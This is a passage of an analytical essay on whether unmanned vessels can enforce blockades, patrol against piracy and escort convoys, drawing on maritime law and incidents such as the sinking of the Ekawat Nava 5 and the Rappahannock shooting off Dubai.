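The part of the American policy that would be easiest to automate has the weakest legal basis. On 16 April the United States claimed a wartime right to search any ship under Treasury sanctions, anywhere outside neutral waters. Software could apply that rule by checking a ship's registration number against a list. But Just Security points out that a domestic sanction does not create a wartime right to board a neutral ship. Navy SEALs boarded one sanctioned tanker, the Tifani, in the Bay of Bengal, and the Pentagon apparently never explained which authority it had used.

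### Mines and exclusion zones

The best objection to requiring human decisions in a blockade is that the United States once enforced one with mines, so no officer had to question a ship's master or decide whether his answer was true. On 8 May 1972 President Nixon announced that American forces had mined Haiphong and other North Vietnamese harbours. The government notified other states and mariners, and the mines stayed inactive for three days so that neutral ships could leave, according to the Lieber Institute's *Russia-Ukraine War at Sea*. To Vima's *Naval Blockades Have Won Wars but Sometimes at Great Cost* reports that the mines effectively stopped supplies moving through Haiphong.

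One argument for enforcing a blockade with mines is that the notice serves as the warning, so a master who knowingly enters a minefield has chosen the risk. The San Remo Manual allows a state to enforce a blockade with a combination of lawful methods and does not exclude mines. A blockade by mines is also impartial in a crude sense, because mines usually detonate regardless of a ship's flag.

The manual permits an attack on a blockade runner only if it clearly resists capture after a warning, and a mine cannot determine whether a ship has done so. A ship may enter the blockaded area because its master has not seen the notice or because jamming has given him a false position. A mine also cannot inspect a relief ship and let it pass. The navy could leave a safe channel through the minefield for relief ships, but people would have to decide which ships may use it.

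The recent blockade suggests that notice alone does not keep every ship away. The United States had publicly announced its terms, yet American forces still redirected 158 ships after July. Mines would probably have deterred some of those ships, since a minefield is more frightening than a notice. Others, whose crews complied once they were contacted, might have sailed into the minefield and been sunk.

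The San Remo Manual also forbids mining that in practice prevents passage between neutral and international waters. A navy might mine the entrance to one Iranian harbour, but mines across the Strait of Hormuz would also close the route to Kuwait and Qatar. Iran mined the strait in 2026 and then reportedly lost track of its mines, according to Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* (2026). In November, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said one tanker on a forbidden route had struck a mine and another had turned back. Iran apparently did enforce its rules with the mines, but a government that has lost track of its mines cannot easily end that enforcement when it makes peace.

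Unmanned vessels can also lay mines. Newsweek's *Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026) reports that on 29 November American forces destroyed an Iranian unmanned boat that they suspected of laying mines. Software could carry out nearly all of such a mission, but a person would still have to decide where to lay the mines and when to arm and remove them.

Under the San Remo Manual, a navy that declares an exclusion zone and warns ships to stay out still may not program its unmanned vessels to fire at anything inside. The same law applies inside the zone as outside it, so the zone does not replace decisions about individual targets. The Newport Manual's second edition likewise holds that Russia still had a duty to avoid attacking civilian and neutral ships inside its Black Sea exclusion zone.

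A zone can still reduce the number of harmless ships that the unmanned vessels have to question. Ships that enter the zone may be blockade runners, but they may also be a fishing boat without a working radio or a tanker with a failed engine, and the navy cannot distinguish them by their presence there alone.

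## Piracy patrol and escort

Piracy patrols and escorts are meant to keep trade routes open, so a navy can't warn all other ships away as it can in an exclusion zone. It has to work among fishing boats, ferries and cargo ships, nearly all of them harmless. The few attackers use the same kinds of boat and differ mainly in what they intend to do. An officer may lose a merchant ship and its crew by waiting too long, or kill fishermen by acting too early.

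Somali pirates attacked 15 ships in the first nine months of 2026, up from three in the same period of 2025, according to the International Maritime Bureau. The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026) reports that Somali pirates carried out all eight of the world's hijackings in those nine months of 2026, although incidents worldwide fell to 51, the fewest in more than three decades.

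In mid-November a tanker east of the Yemeni island of Socotra reported two suspicious boats with four people and a ladder aboard. ABC Color's *Hombres armados secuestran un buque de carga frente a las costas* (2026) notes that ladders are common equipment in attempts to board ships at sea. They are also among the few signs of intent that a camera can detect. With the thermal camera described earlier, a 5-metre ladder would be about nine pixels long at 2 kilometres and 37 at 500 metres, so an unmanned vessel would have to get close to find one. Because few small craft carry pirates, even a good sign like this produces false alarms, so spotting a ladder justifies a closer look but not firing.

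### What counts as piracy and who may act against it

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines piracy as illegal violence, detention or robbery committed for private ends by people aboard a private ship against another ship on the high seas. Under this definition, sailors who take over their own ship are not pirates, because only one ship is involved. Iranian naval boats that seize a tanker are not committing piracy either, because they act for a state, though the seizure may break other laws.

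The piracy rules also depend on location, applying only beyond a country's territorial waters. Inside them, the same attack is armed robbery, and the coastal state has to deal with it. Software can easily check a position against a chart, but a radar track does not show who sent a boat or why.

Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, or a ship that pirates have captured, and may arrest the people aboard and try them in its own courts. Only warships, military aircraft and other clearly marked, authorized government craft may make the seizure. An unmanned vessel might qualify as a government ship even if it does not count as a warship.

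A warship needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to stop and board another ship. It may then send "a boat under the command of an officer" to check the ship's papers, and search the ship if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the boarded ship did nothing to justify it, the warship's state must pay for any loss or damage. An officer could command an unmanned boat remotely, but someone has to board the ship to search it, as in a blockade.

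An arrest needs even more people, to disarm and guard the suspects, treat the wounded and eventually hand everyone over to a court. The court also needs evidence, but pirates who see a warship coming can throw their guns and ladders overboard and may then look much like fishermen. A small unmanned craft that films them before they notice it could preserve the best proof of what they were doing, though a witness would have to explain how the craft made the recording and show that nobody had altered it.

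Between 2009 and the end of 2025, the European Union's counter-piracy mission, Operation Atalanta, contributed to the capture of 177 pirates and the conviction of 145, according to The Maritime Executive's *Hijacked Iranian Dhow Located to Disrupt Potential Further Piracy* (2026). This conviction rate is high, but it excludes suspects whom navies released for lack of evidence.

### Twelve days with a hijacked dhow

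On 24 March 2026, pirates seized the Alwaseemi, an Iranian-flagged fishing dhow, 400 nautical miles east of Mogadishu. EUNAVFOR's *Atalanta Liberates Iranian-Flagged Vessel Hijacked off the Coast of Somalia* reports that a warship found the dhow on 27 March and verified its identity. The warship's aircraft then gathered information about the situation on board the dhow, and the force confirmed the hijacking on 30 March. A second warship joined, and the two kept pressure on the pirates while Somali maritime police worked ashore. On 5 April the pirates abandoned the dhow on the Somali coast. Atalanta's forces then boarded it, gave the crew food, water and medical care, and collected evidence for a prosecution.

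Unmanned vessels could have done much of the searching and following. But it took three days after the dhow was found to confirm that it had been hijacked, which shows that identifying a vessel is not enough to establish who controls it. People also had to decide how much pressure to put on armed men who were holding hostages.

Piracy patrol is police work, even when warships do it. Pirates are criminal suspects, not enemy combatants, so an officer may not kill them just for being pirates. In a 1999 judgment about the tanker Saiga, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described the usual practice for stopping a ship. A patrol first signals the ship to stop, then may fire across its bow, and uses force against it only if those steps fail. Even then, the patrol must try not to endanger life.

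The risk to hostages is a practical reason for the same restraint. In September 2026 police from Puntland, a region of northern Somalia with its own government, launched operations to free two hijacked tankers. On the Sibu 1, all the crew were safe, one pirate died and the police arrested up to 21 suspects. On the Honour 25, five of the crew died. EUNAVFOR's *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* (2026) reports that they died as a result of the police operation, while PortNews' *Global piracy drops to lowest level since 1992 with 51 incidents* (2026) says only that they died before the tanker's recovery. Pirates left two other ships, the Sward and the Eureka, without an assault on either ship. These four cases cannot show whether an assault or waiting is safer, because the police may have acted where waiting looked most dangerous.

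### The sinking of the Ekawat Nava 5

On 18 November 2008, the Indian frigate INS Tabar met three vessels in the Gulf of Aden that its crew took for pirates. Harvard Law School's *Controversy on the Seas* (2008) gives the initial account, in which the pirates fired and the Tabar fired back, sinking their "mother ship", the larger vessel from which pirates launch speedboats.

The supposed mother ship was a Thai trawler, the Ekawat Nava 5, which pirates had seized hours earlier. One of its crew died and 14 were missing. Buncombe (2008), in *Pirate 'mother ship' sunk by India was Thai trawler*, reports that the mistake came out because a Cambodian sailor survived and told the owners what had happened. Passing fishermen had pulled him from the sea four days after the sinking.

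A navy spokesman told the Associated Press that "both its description and its intent were that of a pirate ship", and that men with grenade launchers had fired first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ship sunk by India was hijacked fishing trawler*. This defence has some merit, since pirates did control the trawler and the law let the Tabar seize it. The frigate's crew correctly identified it as a pirate ship, but they apparently did not know who else was aboard.

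The frigate's crew might have known that the trawler had been hijacked. In *Indian warship sinks fishing vessel Ekawatnava 5*, the trawler's owner, Sirichai-Ekawat, says that his company reported the hijacking that morning and that the vessel's identity, photograph and position were sent to the navies in the area. He argues that the frigate must have received the warning because ten hours passed between the hijacking and the sinking. He has an obvious interest in the case, and the delay shows only that a warning could have arrived.

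An unmanned vessel in the Tabar's place would have detected a trawler, two speedboats, armed men and gunfire. A pirate classifier would probably have labelled the scene as the officers did, perhaps with high confidence. Software might have been better than the officers at comparing the trawler with photographs of recently hijacked ships. But a match would have helped only if someone had loaded the photograph and the vessel's orders assumed that a hijacked ship had hostages aboard.

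An unmanned vessel would also have had less reason to shoot back because, unlike the frigate, it would have had no crew under fire. It could have withdrawn beyond the grenades' range of less than a kilometre and followed the trawler until a warship with a boarding team arrived.

The same problem arose again in November 2026, when 12 pirates seized the Iranian-owned fishing vessel Azini with 23 crew aboard. The EU's maritime security centre warned that the vessel resembled earlier mother ships, according to Axadle's *Pirates hijack Iranian-owned fishing vessel off northeastern Somalia*. If everyone stayed aboard, about two thirds of the people on the vessel were victims of the hijacking.

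### The Enrica Lexie and the fishing boat

On 15 February 2012 the Italian tanker Enrica Lexie was about 20 nautical miles off India with six marines aboard as guards. Just Security reports that a small craft approached on what seemed to be a collision course. The marines believed it was about to attack and, according to a legal commentary by Cataldi, flashed signals at it. They then opened fire and killed two fishermen aboard the craft, the St Antony.

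In 2020 an arbitral tribunal found that Italy had breached India's freedom of navigation. According to SCC Online, it awarded India compensation for the deaths, the damage to the boat and the harm to its captain and crew. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2020) shows that much of the case concerned which country had jurisdiction over the incident, so the case offers little guidance on how sure a guard must be before shooting.

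On radar, the St Antony would have kept a steady bearing as it came closer to the tanker. An attacker produces that track, but so does any vessel whose straight course happens to cross the tanker's. Recognizing it as a fishing boat would not have ruled out an attack, because pirates use fishing boats too.

Turning a ship can provide better evidence of an approaching boat's intent than watching the boat for longer. Suppose a boat 3 nautical miles from a tanker is closing at 12 knots, so the two will meet in 15 minutes. The tanker, making 13 knots, turns 30 degrees. If the boat holds its course, they will be about 1.7 nautical miles apart when they would have collided. If it turns to follow, it is probably heading for the tanker on purpose. Software can plan the turn and measure the boat's response, and the test doesn't involve a weapon. It can rule out many boats that are only crossing the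 tanker's path, but it isn't conclusive, since fishermen sometimes steer toward a ship to keep it off their nets.

### A small boat closing on a convoy

An escort's crew can build up evidence in the same way. Suppose a destroyer is guarding three tankers when its radar picks up a speedboat 10 nautical miles away, heading for them at 25 knots. The boat will reach them in 24 minutes, ignoring the convoy's own movement. The officer in charge sends an unmanned craft to meet it at 40 knots. The two craft meet after about nine minutes, giving her a close view of the speedboat nearly 15 minutes before it would reach the tankers.

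| Step | What justifies it | What an innocent crew may suffer | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hail | The boat is heading for the convoy | Annoyance | Software |
| Manoeuvre | It does not answer and keeps coming | Delay, a small risk of collision | Software, within an officer's limits |
| Warning | It follows the convoy's turn or goes round the unmanned craft | Fright, or injury from a badly aimed shot | Software for lights and sirens, an officer for shots |
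| Disabling fire | Its crew has had a clear warning and time to turn, and will soon be able to do harm | Injury, perhaps death | An officer |
| Lethal fire | An attack is imminent and nothing milder will stop it in time | Death | An officer |

Each warning also helps the officer judge the crew's intent. Failure to answer a radio call is weak evidence of hostility, because a fishing boat may have no radio or nobody aboard who speaks English. The unmanned craft can come alongside and repeat the message through a loudspeaker in Arabic, Persian, Hindi and Urdu. If the crew can plainly hear it and still steers for the tankers, hostile intent is more likely. Tracer rounds fired ahead of the bow are harder to misunderstand, though a frightened helmsman may speed up or turn the wrong way.

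Disabling fire is much more dangerous to people on a speedboat than to people on a ship. Gulf News' *Strait of Hormuz* reports that in November 2026 an American aircraft disabled the merchant ship Pacific Archer by firing precision munitions at its stern, without harming the crew. On a 7-metre boat, everyone is within a few metres of the engine. Tangling the propeller with a line would be safer. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Autonomous Ghosts are Reshaping Irregular Warfare and Maritime Security* lists this among the non-lethal methods that Scott Savitz of the research organization RAND suggests for unmanned craft. Laying the line may require crossing close in front of a possible suicide boat, so the task suits a vessel with no crew.

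The steps are meant for a boat whose purpose is unknown. In war, an officer who has positively identified an enemy attack boat may fire without warning. When policing piracy, an officer usually has to follow the steps and may skip one only when there is no time for it.

Warnings work only if there is a crew to respond. In July 2025 Yemen's Houthis sank two bulk carriers in the Red Sea, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C, in attacks that combined gunmen in small boats with explosive drone boats. Like a fishing boat without a radio, a drone boat does not answer a hail. If the escort were certain that nobody was aboard, it could fire early without killing anyone, but attackers know this and have put dummies in such boats.

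### Two minutes off Dubai

On 16 July 2012 the refuelling ship USNS Rappahannock was about 16 kilometres from the port of Jebel Ali when a 15-metre fishing boat came toward its bow at more than 28 knots. The American crew pointed a warning laser at it and fired tracer rounds from a heavy machine gun. They then fired at the boat, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three others. The encounter took less than two minutes, and the Navy estimated that the boat came within 23 metres of the ship, according to Al Dubais (2013), in *US Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting*.

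The crew had two minutes, or about 1,700 metres at 28 knots, to hail and warn the boat, interpret its behaviour and decide what to do. At 23 metres, the boat was less than two seconds from the ship. A gunner fired moments before he received the order. He told investigators that if he had held back, "I didn't know what kind of damage would have occurred". His fear had a basis, since a boat full of explosives had killed 17 sailors on the destroyer USS Cole in 2000.

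The investigators found that he had acted in self-defence and that the boat's fast approach had led the guards to reasonably believe it posed an imminent threat. Dubai's police chief said that the boat "was in its right course and did not pose any danger", but the quotation, as printed in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting*, comes from an initial inquiry. The Navy investigated without help from the United Arab Emirates. Both accounts could be right, because the test under the American rules is whether a belief in hostile intent is reasonable, and a reasonable belief can be false.

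On the day of the shooting, the Navy had already described the boat's movement as a "deliberate approach" in CENTCOM's *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (2012). The sailors had observed the boat's speed, course and lack of response, and "deliberate" was an inference from these.

A machine would have measured the speed and course more accurately and would have had no memory of the Cole. But it would also have fired if its orders treated a fast approach and an unheeded warning as hostile intent. A lock on the gun could have made it wait for the order to fire. That would have prevented the early shots but probably not the shooting, since the order was moments away.

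More time would have helped the crew more than a better trigger. An unmanned craft stationed 3 nautical miles out, on the side the boat came from, would have met it about six and a half minutes before it reached the ship, giving the crew more than three times as long as they had. They could have used loudspeakers, seen what was on the boat's deck and turned the ship. The Navy drew a similar lesson, expanding its escorts for ships heading into port and helping distribute leaflets in Hindi, Urdu and other languages telling fishermen to stay clear. But so many boats use the waters near a port that an escort would often be chasing one when the next appeared.

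### What an unmanned escort can do without judging intent

Scouting is the best-established task. In August 2023, a 13-foot drone boat, the Arabian Fox, sailed ahead of the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner through the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Drive's *Drone Boat Leading Navy Ships In The Strait Of Hormuz*. The drone boat has day and night cameras, can reach 40 knots and follows set routes by itself. Its 36-hour endurance suits a passage through a strait better than a long ocean crossing.

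Blocking may be more useful still, because it works whether or not the approaching boat is hostile. An unmanned craft that stays between a speedboat and a tanker delays an innocent crew by a minute or two. If the boat is full of explosives, it may hit the blocker instead of the tanker. Military Times reports open-source estimates of about $1.1 million for a Corsair, far less than a loaded tanker. Blocking therefore lets the officer wait to judge the crew's intent until the boat tries to force its way past, when she will know more. The software must still keep within limits on speed and distance, because a blocker can kill people without firing if it rams a fishing boat.

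Acting as a decoy requires even less judgment. An unmanned ship can carry reflectors or transmit signals to look like a more valuable target. According to CSBA, an American defence think tank, some proponents want such ships to attract the first volley of anti-ship missiles. An unmanned ship can also launch interceptors against missiles and drones, within the limits that protect friendly aircraft.

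In *Pickets, Pouncers, Protectors*, Clark and Byrd propose that Australia use uncrewed pickets to detect and respond to threats, a mix of crewed and uncrewed forces to delay or stop them, and crewed "protectors" to move in to help or to defend the most important places. Britain plans uncrewed missile barges, submarine hunters and radar pickets for service between 2030 and 2035, but the Lowy Institute argues that experiments have not resolved the difficulties of relying on such ships.

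A navy could let software scout, block and decoy on its own, since none of these tasks includes deciding that a boat's crew means to attack. It could still require an officer's approval before the unmanned vessel fires at a boat that may have people in it.

### Convoys in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz

Recent convoys have relied mainly on crewed ships and aircraft. In the Red Sea, the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down at least nine Houthi drones and a ballistic missile, according to Breaking Defense (2026). When the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute warned in March 2026 that Iran could overwhelm the escorts' defences. He thought the Navy would also need an air campaign against the launchers.

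The first American attempt, Project Freedom, began on 4 May with destroyers, more than 100 aircraft, unmanned systems and about 15,000 personnel, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Launches Project Freedom to Escort Ships Out of Hormuz*. Two American-flagged merchant ships got through that day. Army Recognition's *Project Freedom Reveals How US Destroyers Would Protect Hormuz Shipping* reports that more than 1,550 commercial ships remained in the Gulf. Naval analyst Steven Wills, quoted by Janes, wrote that the destroyers had withstood attacks by cruise missiles, drones and small boats.

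President Trump soon abandoned the public escort plan. By June, ships were leaving more quietly, with their transponders off and close to the Omani coast to avoid mines, while the US military coordinated with their owners, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Forces Help Ships Leave Hormuz With Quiet Project Freedom* (2026). An unmanned escort that flags ships as suspicious when their transponders are off would also flag the ships it was protecting, so someone would have to enter the expected ships into its software.

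More than 4,000 commercial vessels had passed through the strait under American protection by the end of November, according to CENTCOM figures in Arab News' *US says it destroyed Iranian sea drone attempting to lay mines*. The figures are good evidence that protection on this scale is possible, but they do not show how many ships had an escort beside them, how many small boats the escorts challenged or how often the escorts were wrong.

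At least two incidents raise that last question. In early May, CENTCOM said its helicopters had destroyed Iranian small boats threatening commercial shipping. *Iran says US strike in Strait of Hormuz killed 5 civilians* (Turan, 2026) reports that, according to an Iranian military source, the helicopters hit two boats carrying cargo from Oman and killed five civilians. On 30 November, Iranian state media said an American drone had struck a fishing boat near Sirik and that one of the three people aboard was missing. Hours later, CENTCOM announced that it had destroyed an unmanned Iranian minelayer, but Tehran offered no immediate evidence that the two reports concerned the same strike.

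Both governments have reasons to slant their accounts, so neither case proves a mistake. But the two cases show that the Rappahannock problem persists. If an unmanned craft filmed each boat up close before anyone fired, investigators would have a record, provided the navy agreed to release it.

Public accounts contain much less detail about what unmanned vessels did for the convoys. In May Britain promised mine-hunting drones for a multinational mission in the strait. SOFX's *UK to Deploy First Operational Drone Boat Fleet* (2026) describes this as the Royal Navy's first acknowledged operational deployment of uncrewed surface vessels. Hunting mines makes a route safer without requiring anyone to judge a crew's intentions. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) told Military Times that the war's public examples were a moment for learning, "not a fully formed vision of the future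 fight".

### Whether an empty ship deters

An escort is also meant to deter attacks. Pirates fear capture, and a state may fear the consequences of killing another state's sailors. An unmanned vessel cannot capture anyone and has no sailors to lose, so attackers may think they can ram it, shoot at it or tow it away with little risk. Iran's attempts to seize American Saildrones suggest that this concern is reasonable.

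Richard Dunley, a naval historian in Australia, accepts that unmanned vessels can deter by detection, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. But he told Laird (2023), in *A Different Slant on Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, that a government needs a crewed ship to show it is ready to go further. In his view, a warship's name and history are part of the message. Dunley (2024), in *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty?*, adds that operators and adversaries are still working out how to regard uncrewed platforms, which affects diplomacy and escalation.

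Symbolism probably matters less to pirates than to foreign ministries. Pirates may care mainly whether a warship's helicopter can arrive before they board the merchant ship, so an unmanned patrol that calls one in time could deter them quite well. A vessel full of missiles can also deter an attack by being able to defeat it, with or without a crew.

The opposite argument is that a government is under less pressure to retaliate if nobody dies when its escort sinks. The United States did not retaliate with force when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, or when Russian fighters forced down an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics* describes research by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, which found that destroying a drone tends to provoke a milder response than destroying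 a crewed platform.

Panter, in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, doubts that these lessons carry over to ships. Unmanned vessels will usually work in groups with crewed ships, so disabling one may weaken a whole fleet and look like the start of a war. Governments may also take more risks with uncrewed ships. Panter adds that a vessel nobody can recall could be used to dare an opponent to shoot first. Such a vessel would be a very credible threat as an escort, but nobody could call it off if it threatened a fishing boat.

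CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* finds that unmanned systems could either reduce or increase the risk of escalation. Commanders with no lives at stake may wait longer before they fire, which helps when a boat's intent is unclear. They may also worry less about the consequences of sending a drone somewhere provocative, and sailors who meet a foreign drone may not know how their standing orders apply to it. The Forge objects that the study is mostly conceptual and lacks cases. That criticism is fair, although the drone losses cited for the opposing view are few and involve aircraft.

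The two arguments can be put together. The chance that a voyage leads to wider fighting is

chance of an attack × chance that an attack leads to wider fighting

Suppose an opponent attacks a crewed escort on 1% of voyages, and half of those attacks escalate. The risk of escalation is then 0.5% per voyage. If the opponent attacks an unmanned escort on 10% of voyages but only 5% of those attacks escalate, the risk is the same. With these invented figures, the unmanned escort is safer only if it attracts fewer than ten times as many attacks as the crewed one, and nobody has yet published data showing whether it would.

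Politics also affects how navies respond to attempts to seize an unmanned vessel. American forces recovered a towed Saildrone without firing in 2022, but during the war in 2026 they destroyed two boats that they said were trying to take another, though neither Saildrone had anyone aboard.

The loss of an escort may matter less than the threat to the convoy it protects. An opponent who sinks an unmanned escort and then attacks a crewed tanker gains little protection from retaliation. A navy can make this clear by keeping a crewed warship within reach, which can also board a suspect boat or rescue people from the water.

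Some escorts that look uncrewed may have people aboard, out of sight. Panter expects navies to sail partly crewed vessels for years while the technology matures. An attacker who thinks he is destroying only equipment could kill several sailors, and their government would then have to decide whether to believe he didn't know people were aboard.
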